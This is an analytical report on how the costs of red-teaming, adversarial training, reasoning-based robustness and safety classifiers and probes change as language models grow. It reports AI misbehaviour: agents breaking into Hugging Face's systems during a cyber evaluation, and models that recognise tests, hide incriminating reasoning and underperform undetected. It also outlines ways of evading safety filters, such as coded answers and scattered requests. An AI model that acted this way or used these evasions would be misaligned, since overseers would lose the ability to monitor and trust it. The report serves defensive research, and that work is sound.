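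"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" (Ganguli et al., 2022) reported that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and that the other versions tested showed no trend. The version that chose from 16 answers was the hardest to attack at any size, partly because it was evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model scored as well on harmlessness without generating 16 answers each time.

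The RLHF trend appeared in the preference model's scores but not in the attackers' ratings of their success. RLHF had trained the models to get high scores from that preference model, so the trend may partly reflect over-optimisation. The preference model had also learned from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter model with the longer prompt, so its training data may have suited the largest RLHF model best. By the attackers' ratings, the number of attempts per success did not clearly depend on model size, which would give this part of the labour a scaling exponent of about 0.

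Two years later, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attack methods, most of them automated, on 33 models and defences. It found no correlation between size and robustness in six model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Attack success rates were stable within each family but differed greatly between families, and the researchers concluded that training data and methods mattered far more than size.

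*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) reported no general relationship between size and safety across 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. Larger models were more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families, but safer in Google's Gemma family. Some of these trends rest on very few models, since GPT-OSS, for example, comes in only two sizes.

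| Study | Parameters | Attackers | What counted against the model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2.7–52 billion | Crowdworkers in open conversation | A low harmlessness score, or the attacker's own rating | RLHF models harder to attack by the score, no clear trend by the rating |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 7–70 billion | Mostly automated methods | Any attempt at the harmful task, even an incompetent one | None within families |
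| Li and colleagues | 3–235 billion | Existing attack prompts and prompts rewritten by a model | Harmful content in the answer or in the reasoning before it | More vulnerable in most families |

### Why the results differ

Training can change a model's robustness without changing its size. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters before and after DeepSeek had trained it on reasoning examples from R1. The success rate of one type of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Ganguli and colleagues used the same training recipe at all three sizes, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate, but their results apply only to that recipe. Developers of commercial and open model families may put more effort into training some sizes than others.

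A model may resist one kind of attacker but not another, and a crowdworker in a conversation of a few turns is a much weaker opponent than a program that searches for successful attacks. Human attackers also improve with practice. The organisers of the 2025 contest warn that the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined late.

*HarmBench* shows how grading can change the result. For most harmful tasks, Mazeika and colleagues counted any clear attempt as a success for the attacker, even a program that didn't work. For copyright, they required the model to reproduce the protected text, and the largest models did so more often. The researchers suggest that smaller models could not recall the text. Grading by results, unlike grading by attempts, measures ability as well as willingness, so larger models can look less safe even if they refuse just as often.

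Li and colleagues counted harmful content in a model's reasoning even when its final answer was safe. On one test set, this affects the comparison between two Qwen3 models:

| How the model ran and what counted | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 8.8% harmful | 7.0% harmful |
| With reasoning, final answer only | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| With reasoning, answer and reasoning both counted | 15.6% | 21.9% |

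The larger model was slightly safer without extended reasoning. It was less safe with reasoning, and most of that difference came from the reasoning text. Whether the hidden reasoning should count against the model depends on whether users can read it.

All three sets of results can therefore be correct. RLHF may have made Anthropic's larger models safer in 2022 by one measure, while developers' choices mattered more than size in the later models that Mazeika and Li tested. None of the studies recorded how much human time it took to find a failure at each model size.

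### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long experts took to jailbreak two unnamed models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier model and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

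At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues' researchers earned, the search cost $25 on the earlier model and a little over $1,050 on the later one. Either sum is negligible for a large developer. The 40-fold ratio depends heavily on the starting point. The expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability on the earlier model but had to develop a new method for the later one. Fixing one well-known vulnerability can raise the time required from minutes to hours, even if the next one is no harder to find than before.

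AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including refusal training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. It does not give the models' sizes, so the two times cannot be used to calculate a scaling exponent. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives better evidence that size was not the cause. On the same model, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The talk attributes this 30-fold difference to the developer's investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests.

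AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 contest. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models can even be easier to attack if they understand messages that a weaker monitoring model does not.

Later figures do not continue the 40-fold comparison. The six hours for GPT-5.5 were for hacking, which developers may guard against less heavily than biological misuse, so the figure doesn't show that progress stopped. FAR.AI measured money instead of expert time. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while searches costing more than $14,200 found none on the other two models. FAR.AI deliberately used a basic set of published techniques, so a skilled team might still succeed on those two.

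OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and every non-refusal counted as a success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success with Astra, compared with 2.4 with Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, not to size.

No public data series shows how the cost of human red-teaming changes as models get larger. Producing one would require attackers of equal skill to pursue the same harms, to the same standard, on several sizes of one model family, and to count the cost of repairs and retests. Institutional budgets are no substitute, because they cover much more than red-teaming. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, and that its US counterpart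 will receive about $10 million this year. Hours of work are also hard to compare over time. The article describes AISI staff using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, so an expert's hour now includes far more attempts than a crowdworker's hour did in 2022.

### More domains and longer tasks

As models learn specialist subjects such as virology, red teams need experts in those subjects to test them. AISI now tests advanced models in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action, which need different specialists. It has also found that strong protection against biological misuse often doesn't extend to other harms, so developers can't assume a model is safe in every area after testing one.

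Tests for agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, take much more work to build than lists of questions. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring hacking ability. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI tested the models without their safeguards, so the test measured capability rather than resistance to misuse. But developers need such results to decide how much protection a model requires.

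Running the test was cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The more capable model was cheaper to test because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts cost roughly $2,000 at the median price. By comparison, one engineer working for five months at $150 an hour would cost about $130,000, and AISI also had help from a US security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

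The cost of building a test recurs when models become too capable for the existing one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". AISI can still use it to compare how quickly models finish, but needs a harder test to find their limits. Tests of resistance to attack have the same problem. On one OpenAI test of whether instructions hidden in outside data could mislead a model, GPT-5.1 scored 64.9%, GPT-5.2 scored 97.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. OpenAI dropped the test when it released GPT-6 Astra. If a test costs B to build and remains informative for j releases, it costs B/j per release. Faster progress reduces j, so the cost per release can rise even if B stays the same.

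### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently than in ordinary use. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The model may not have changed its behaviour in all of them. If testers discarded those samples, they would need about 1.7 times as many runs to get the same number of usable ones.

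Extra runs will not solve the problem if a model can recognise a test without revealing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected. OpenAI acknowledges that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

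Developers can instead make tests more like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took users' past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the final answer. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a person reading one turn a minute would need nearly 200 hours to find one violation, so OpenAI used automatic labelling. Such samples represent ordinary use well, but may contain few of the determined attacks that red-teamers are hired to invent.

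### Keeping the test contained

A capable agent can do real damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then imposed stricter controls on training and testing, and strengthened them again when it determined that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. It isolated the models more strictly, encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all of Astra's tool use and kept staff on call to stop it. OpenAI also required alignment tests before wider internal use and paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules.

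Containment can also delay development, as in OpenAI's 11-day halt to training and evaluation, described earlier. Such delays may cost a developer more than the testers do. Containment costs depend more on what a model can do than on its number of parameters. They can rise suddenly when a model crosses a danger threshold, and a power law fitted to smaller, harmless models would not predict the jump.

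## Automated attacks against adversarial training: compute on both sides

Automating the search for failures shifts the main cost from people's time to compute. The developer can also train the model directly on the failures found, which is called adversarial training.

### The loop and its two costs

In adversarial training, a program searches for inputs that make the model fail, the developer trains the model on those inputs with the correct responses, and the program then attacks the retrained model. The search has to start again each round because the model has learned to resist many of the earlier attacks.

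Suppose there are R rounds with A attacks in each, the model processes K tokens during each attack, and it then trains on T tokens. For a dense model with N parameters, the number of operations is at least

cost = R·N·(2·A·K + 6·T)

The first term in the brackets covers the search, and the second covers the training. Attacks that also calculate how changes to the input would affect the output need up to three times as many operations per token.

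Both terms are multiplied by N, so the scaling exponent is 1 if the rounds and attacks stay the same at every size. It falls below 1 if larger models need fewer rounds or shorter searches, and rises above 1 if they need more rounds or longer searches.

Most of the compute for adversarial training probably goes to searching for attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained on 1,000 examples per round, almost all shorter than about 1,000 tokens. Five rounds therefore covered about 5 million tokens at most, or under 0.002% of the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain the Pythia models. Adversarial training in the paper's main graph used roughly 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute, so training on the examples can explain only a small part of the total.

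### Howe and colleagues' experiments

Howe and colleagues, mostly at FAR.AI, used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models are better for measuring the effect of size because they were all trained on the same text.

They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks. In four of them, the models had to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. In the other two, which used Anthropic's preference data, the models had to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. No model reached 75% accuracy on either of these two, even without an attack. In a seventh task, safety-trained Qwen2.5 models responded to harmful questions, and another model judged whether they had refused.

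Classifiers are very different from chatbots, but testing them avoids arguments about what counts as a harmful answer. An attack succeeded only if it made the model misclassify an input it had previously classified correctly, so a small model wouldn't look vulnerable just because it was bad at the task.

The researchers counted the operations the defender used for both the search and the training, and those the attacker used on one input. They divided each count by the compute used to pretrain the same model, which for Pythia is about 1.8 × 10^12 × N operations.

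### What size does without adversarial training

Whether larger models were harder to attack depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On word length, model size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust when judging harmlessness but not when recognising spam.

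On harmful questions, robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this was because these models, unlike the classifiers, had already been through some safety training. This fits Ganguli and colleagues' finding that only their RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew.

Spending more on the attack worked much more predictably. If p is the success rate and κ the attack compute, the data roughly followed

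p / (1 − p) = c·κ^a

where c and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. While p is small, the success rate itself grows as κ^a. With a = 1, for example, doubling the compute raises a 2% success rate to about 3.9%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra compute bought the attacker less, but the password and word-length tasks showed little sign of this with the strongest attack. The curves have no threshold beyond which further attack compute stops helping.

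Adversarial training improved robustness with much less compute than a larger model required. *Effects of Scale* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that roughly 30 times as much pretraining compute cut the attack success rate on film reviews from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training that used less than 2% of pretraining compute cut attack success rates from 95% to 2%.

### Fewer examples, more compute

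In each round of adversarial training, the researchers found 200 new attacked examples, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. They made the search up to eight times longer as training went on, because a search of fixed length eventually stopped finding failures. The largest models went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, so that each size used a similar amount of compute.

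On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so there was little sign of an alignment tax on the task itself.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a model ten times larger needs half as many rounds. Each round takes ten times the compute, so the total is five times higher. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model's pretraining also took ten times the compute, and the ratio of adversarial training compute to pretraining compute is halved. Howe and colleagues call larger models "less compute efficient" because they count total operations. A developer who looks at the ratio would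 reach the opposite conclusion. Canale later reanalyzed the data and also found that the compute needed grows more slowly than model size.

The first round or so of adversarial training took very little compute. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, as much as ten such attacks, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attacker now needed more than ten attacks per success, up from two, so after two successes the attacker's extra compute would have at least matched the compute used for training.

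### Attacks the model has not trained on

These figures assume that the developer trains the model against the attack it will face. When the researchers trained against their strongest attack and tested with a weaker one, the protection carried over at every model size. It also carried over to a longer search with the same attack.

Adversarial training protected models less well when the attack changed form. After a slight change, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. After a bigger change, training did not reliably protect models of any size. Larger models may therefore need less retraining for each new variant, but the developer still has to find the variants that training doesn't cover.

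### When both sides double their compute

The offence–defence balance can be measured by how much more compute an attacker needs to keep the same success rate after the defender increases adversarial training. If D is the defence compute and A is now the compute for one attack, then over a limited range

A = k·D^s

where k is a constant and s is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes. If s is 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double too. If s is below 1, the attacker can keep up by less than doubling. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every size they plotted for spam, with the success rate held at 2%. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

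Even at a slope of 1, the two sides can use very different amounts of compute. On Howe and colleagues' main graph, defence takes roughly 10^−4 to 10^−2 of pretraining compute, and attacking one input takes roughly 10^−8 to 10^−6. A round example within those ranges is defence at 10^−3 and attack at 10^−7 for the Pythia model with 909 million parameters, whose pretraining took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations. The paper gives no numerical slopes, so the last column of the table uses 0.5 as an illustration.

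| Operations | Before | Defence doubles, slope 1 | Defence doubles, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.6 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Attack on one input | 1.6 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 |
| Attack per success, at 2% | 8.2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^16 |

The defender initially uses 10,000 times as much compute as an attacker uses on one input, or 200 times as much as an attacker uses per success. Doubling the defender's compute adds 1.6 × 10^18 operations. The attackers' extra compute would match that after 200 successes if the slope is 1, or about 480 if it is 0.5.

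Whether 200 is a large number depends on how widely the model is used. The developer runs adversarial training once, and a popular classifier may face millions of attacks. But the researchers searched for a separate attack on each input. An attacker who finds one attack that works on many inputs also runs the search only once.

*Effects of Scale* also warns that relative costs are a poor guide to whether attackers can afford an attack. FAR.AI's attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cost under $300 each. If better defences made those attacks 100 times more expensive, each would still cost less than $30,000, which a criminal group could probably pay.

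### Whether defence wins in the long run

Although attackers gain when both sides double their compute on a model of fixed size, Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually win by making models larger. Their graph shows that when the same share of pretraining compute goes to defence, attacking a larger model takes a larger share of its pretraining compute. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it.

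In the example above, this would require a 10,000-fold change in the ratio of attack to defence compute for one input. The graph covers models up to 6.7 billion parameters, less than a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3, and shows one task, one attack and one model family. Howe and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the trend continuing.

The team was also less optimistic a few months earlier. For spam, *Effects of Scale* found rough parity on smaller models and a possible advantage for attackers on larger ones. For film reviews, it found a clear advantage for attackers. Gleave, the paper's senior author, said in an October 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, that attackers were still well ahead and that model size made little difference to their lead. He argued that larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting. He thought adversarial training would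 have to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be a viable defence.

Adversarial training may well become more efficient. Howe and colleagues note that other researchers have found faster ways to generate adversarial examples, by altering a model's internal activations instead of its input text. Since searching for attacks probably takes most of the compute, a faster search could change both the level and slope of the curves.

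Gleave seems to have become more hopeful since. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a 2026 interview with him, describes him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse. By then, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood FAR.AI's attacks. But their developers combine several kinds of protection, so the models' resistance is weak evidence about adversarial training alone.

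### Spending the compute at answer time

A developer can also increase robustness by having the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied only how much the models reasoned, without adversarially training them for the tasks or telling them anything about the attacks.

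On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted into the question, more reasoning usually pushed the attack success rate towards zero. It did the same in most tests where a model read a web page containing hidden instructions. In a few cases, the success rate rose at first as reasoning increased, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

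The researchers also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers looked for 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried those attacks at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
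| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. With only 20 successes at each level, chance would typically shift each average by about a fifth, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable. The top three levels were about equally vulnerable to attacks found at other levels.

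More reasoning did not help much when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that could rephrase requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Its rephrased requests often had no visible harmful purpose, and the answers contained information with both legitimate and harmful uses. The grader compared these answers with the original harmful request and counted them as successes, although OpenAI's policy may have allowed them. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the grader and the policy. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but developers still have to decide what the rule should be.

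Attackers can also sometimes get a model to reason less, which removes the protection. The attack worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can detect it by monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but become less robust if attackers can see it. This resembles Li and colleagues' result on Qwen3, where most of the larger model's disadvantage came from its reasoning text. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain this. Longer reasoning therefore works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

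The developer pays for adversarial training once but for longer reasoning with every answer. Suppose that adversarial training takes 0.1% of pretraining compute and that longer reasoning adds 1,000 tokens per answer. If D is now the number of pretraining tokens, the two cost the same when

0.001 × 6·N·D = 2·N × 1,000 × Q

where Q is the number of answers. N cancels, so the break-even point does not depend on model size. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3, it comes after 45 million answers, which a popular service would soon pass. Only part of this cost belongs to safety, though, since longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers.

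### When the attacker falls behind the target

Many automated red-teaming systems use one language model to attack another. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 attacker-target pairs and found that attacks succeed far less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

A developer who keeps using the same attacker will therefore find fewer failures in each new model, even if the models are no safer. Upgrading the attacker avoids this but takes more compute. If attacker and target process the same number of tokens, an attacker with 7 billion parameters adds 1% to the compute needed to search a target with 700 billion, and an attacker as large as the target doubles it. If the attacker grows in proportion to the target, the exponent stays at 1 but the search takes more compute at every size. The developer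 of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as an attacker, so it has to use the model against itself, run more attempts or hire people.

Adversarial training also helps less when the attacks used in training are weak. Howe and colleagues trained models against random attacks, then tested them with their strongest attack. Its success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

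## Safety filters: the running cost of classifiers and probes

Because a filter runs on every exchange, the natural comparison for its cost is the cost of running the model it guards.

### What a filter adds to each exchange

Suppose that the model has N parameters and the filter has R, and that both process the same T tokens. At about 2 operations per parameter for each token,

overhead = (2·R·T) / (2·N·T) = R/N

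A classifier with 8 billion parameters adds 10% to the compute of an 80-billion-parameter model and 1% to that of an 800-billion-parameter one. If the filter a model needs scales as N^γ, where N is the model's parameter count, the percentage overhead scales as N^(γ − 1). It falls as models get larger when γ is below 1 and stays constant when γ is 1.

This formula fits filters that only read, but some filters also write out their reasoning before they decide. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Models prompted to reason about the input and output before judging them wrote about 483 tokens per exchange, 80% as many as the average answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that monitoring every exchange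 with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost.

### Passing on only the suspicious traffic

Most exchanges are harmless, and a cascade takes advantage of this. A cheap filter reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ and the second costs c₂, both as shares of the model's own cost, and the first stage passes on a share e of the traffic, then

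overhead = c₁ + e·c₂

If the first stage costs 1% and the second costs 25% but runs on only 5% of the traffic, the total overhead is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%. Running the second stage on everything would cost 11 times as much. The overhead also depends on what users send, and would rise to 6% if the first stage flagged 20% of exchanges.

The second stage cannot catch an attack that never reaches it. If the first stage sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 98% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Developers therefore set the first stage to send on too much, because a false alarm there only uses some extra compute, while one at the second stage turns a legitimate user away.

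### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. They used a language model to write training examples for each kind, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other rechecks the model's answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

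They built two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. For the first, a prototype, they fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet into classifiers that guarded the same model. They invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result applies to a system too restrictive for practical use.

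The second version was meant for practical use. It used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the model alone, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

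Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% from Anthropic's prices per token, not from the number of operations, so it would change if the prices did. Almost all of this cost comes from processing the user's input a second time. The input classifier handles 97% of the tokens the two classifiers process, because inputs are much longer than answers.

The output classifier accounts for the other 3% of tokens and seems worth using. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, the prototype's input classifier cut the attack success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Classifiers also take work to install correctly. One attack on the prototype appeared to succeed completely, but the researchers later found that a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

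### The successor and its 3.5%

Further testing showed that attackers could evade classifiers that judge inputs and outputs separately. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. They then reduced its running cost, first by using a cascade of two classifiers and then by replacing the first of these with a probe.

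| System | Cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% that Cunningham and colleagues report as "relative compute overhead" is a share of the previous filter's compute, not the guarded model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead relative to the model at roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The two figures are consistent if the older filter would have added nearly 30% to the compute for the same traffic, which is not far from the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues calculated for a different model.

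Most of the last reduction can be worked out from the cascade's own figures. Its first stage was about a third the size of its second and processed every exchange, while the second processed about 10% of them, so the first stage used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute cuts the total from 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which brings the total to 3.5. The cascade design produced only part of the earlier 5.4-fold reduction from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade, since a newer classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of 3.

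The evidence that the production system is also the most robust is weaker than the evidence on its cost. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one such vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in the same number of attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the production system and the two intermediate systems could easily be due to chance.

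No attacker in the programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic has so far reported no universal jailbreak of the production system. However, AISI had found one in every system it tested, so it is only limited reassurance that a bounty programme found none.

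The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper and reports an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the last-generation system refused 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the production system.

### OpenAI's 16%

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports a much higher figure. OpenAI uses an internal model, Safety Reasoner, to reason about whether content breaks a written safety policy. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute.

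OpenAI's 16% is not comparable with Anthropic's 1%, for several reasons. The percentages have different denominators. OpenAI's total includes the safety reasoning itself, so 16% of the total is 19% on top of everything else. OpenAI does not define total compute or name the launches, and 16% is the highest value among them, not an average. Anthropic's filter also checks only text, for help with a few kinds of weapon, while OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner for subjects that include biology and self-harm, and to check images and videos step by step as a model generates them.

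OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and more compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. A filter's running cost at launch may therefore overstate its cost a few months later.

OpenAI's design is otherwise similar to Anthropic's. In areas such as biology, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. OpenAI sometimes runs the review alongside the answer so users do not have to wait. Users may then see part of an unsafe answer before OpenAI can intervene.

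### How large the filter has to be

Whether the overhead falls as models get larger depends on γ, the rate at which the necessary filter grows. None of these teams measured γ. Measuring it would require finding the smallest adequate filter for guarded models of several sizes, but the published experiments vary only the filter.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. The larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, and larger input classifiers handled unfamiliar attacks better. OpenAI's two public filters differ less in performance. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the 120-billion-parameter model applied several policies to a text without error 46.3% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter model 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on the same multi-policy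 test, so a higher score was possible. On two public moderation tests, the larger model was no better than the smaller one.

Disguised requests are the best reason to expect γ to be above zero. A model may be able to decode a puzzle and answer in the same code when its filter can do neither. For now, disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of scientific knowledge from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, which would make its answers more useful to the attacker. Anthropic has kept using its small Haiku models as classifiers but moved to a newer Haiku when it upgraded the system, so a filter may need to become more capable even if it does not become much larger.

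### Reading the model's own activations

A probe avoids part of this problem because it reuses the guarded model's processing of the text. As the model handles each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the multiplication and addition.

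For a model with L layers and d numbers in each, a probe that reads every layer takes about 2·L·d operations per token. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, that is about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. A standard language model's parameter count, N, grows roughly as L·d², so if depth and width increase in proportion, the probe's compute grows as N^(2/3) and its share of the model's compute falls as N^(−1/3).

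Training a probe to judge an answer in progress takes some care, because the labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as half harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger the probe.

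On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better when set to the same rate of false alarms on ordinary chats, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The production system uses such an average for the exchanges that reach its second stage.

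### Scaling laws for probes

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how well probes work on models of different sizes. They trained probes for six tasks on 20 models from five open families, using between 32 and a million labels. The tasks were to recognise false statements, an assistant's agreement with false claims, content that breaks a given policy, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmful instructions hidden in data.

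Existing datasets were too easy or too small, so Wu and Wei built their own from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. A probe therefore cannot score well just by detecting a suspicious topic. In one pair, the first request asks which printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the second asks which can produce passable stage money.

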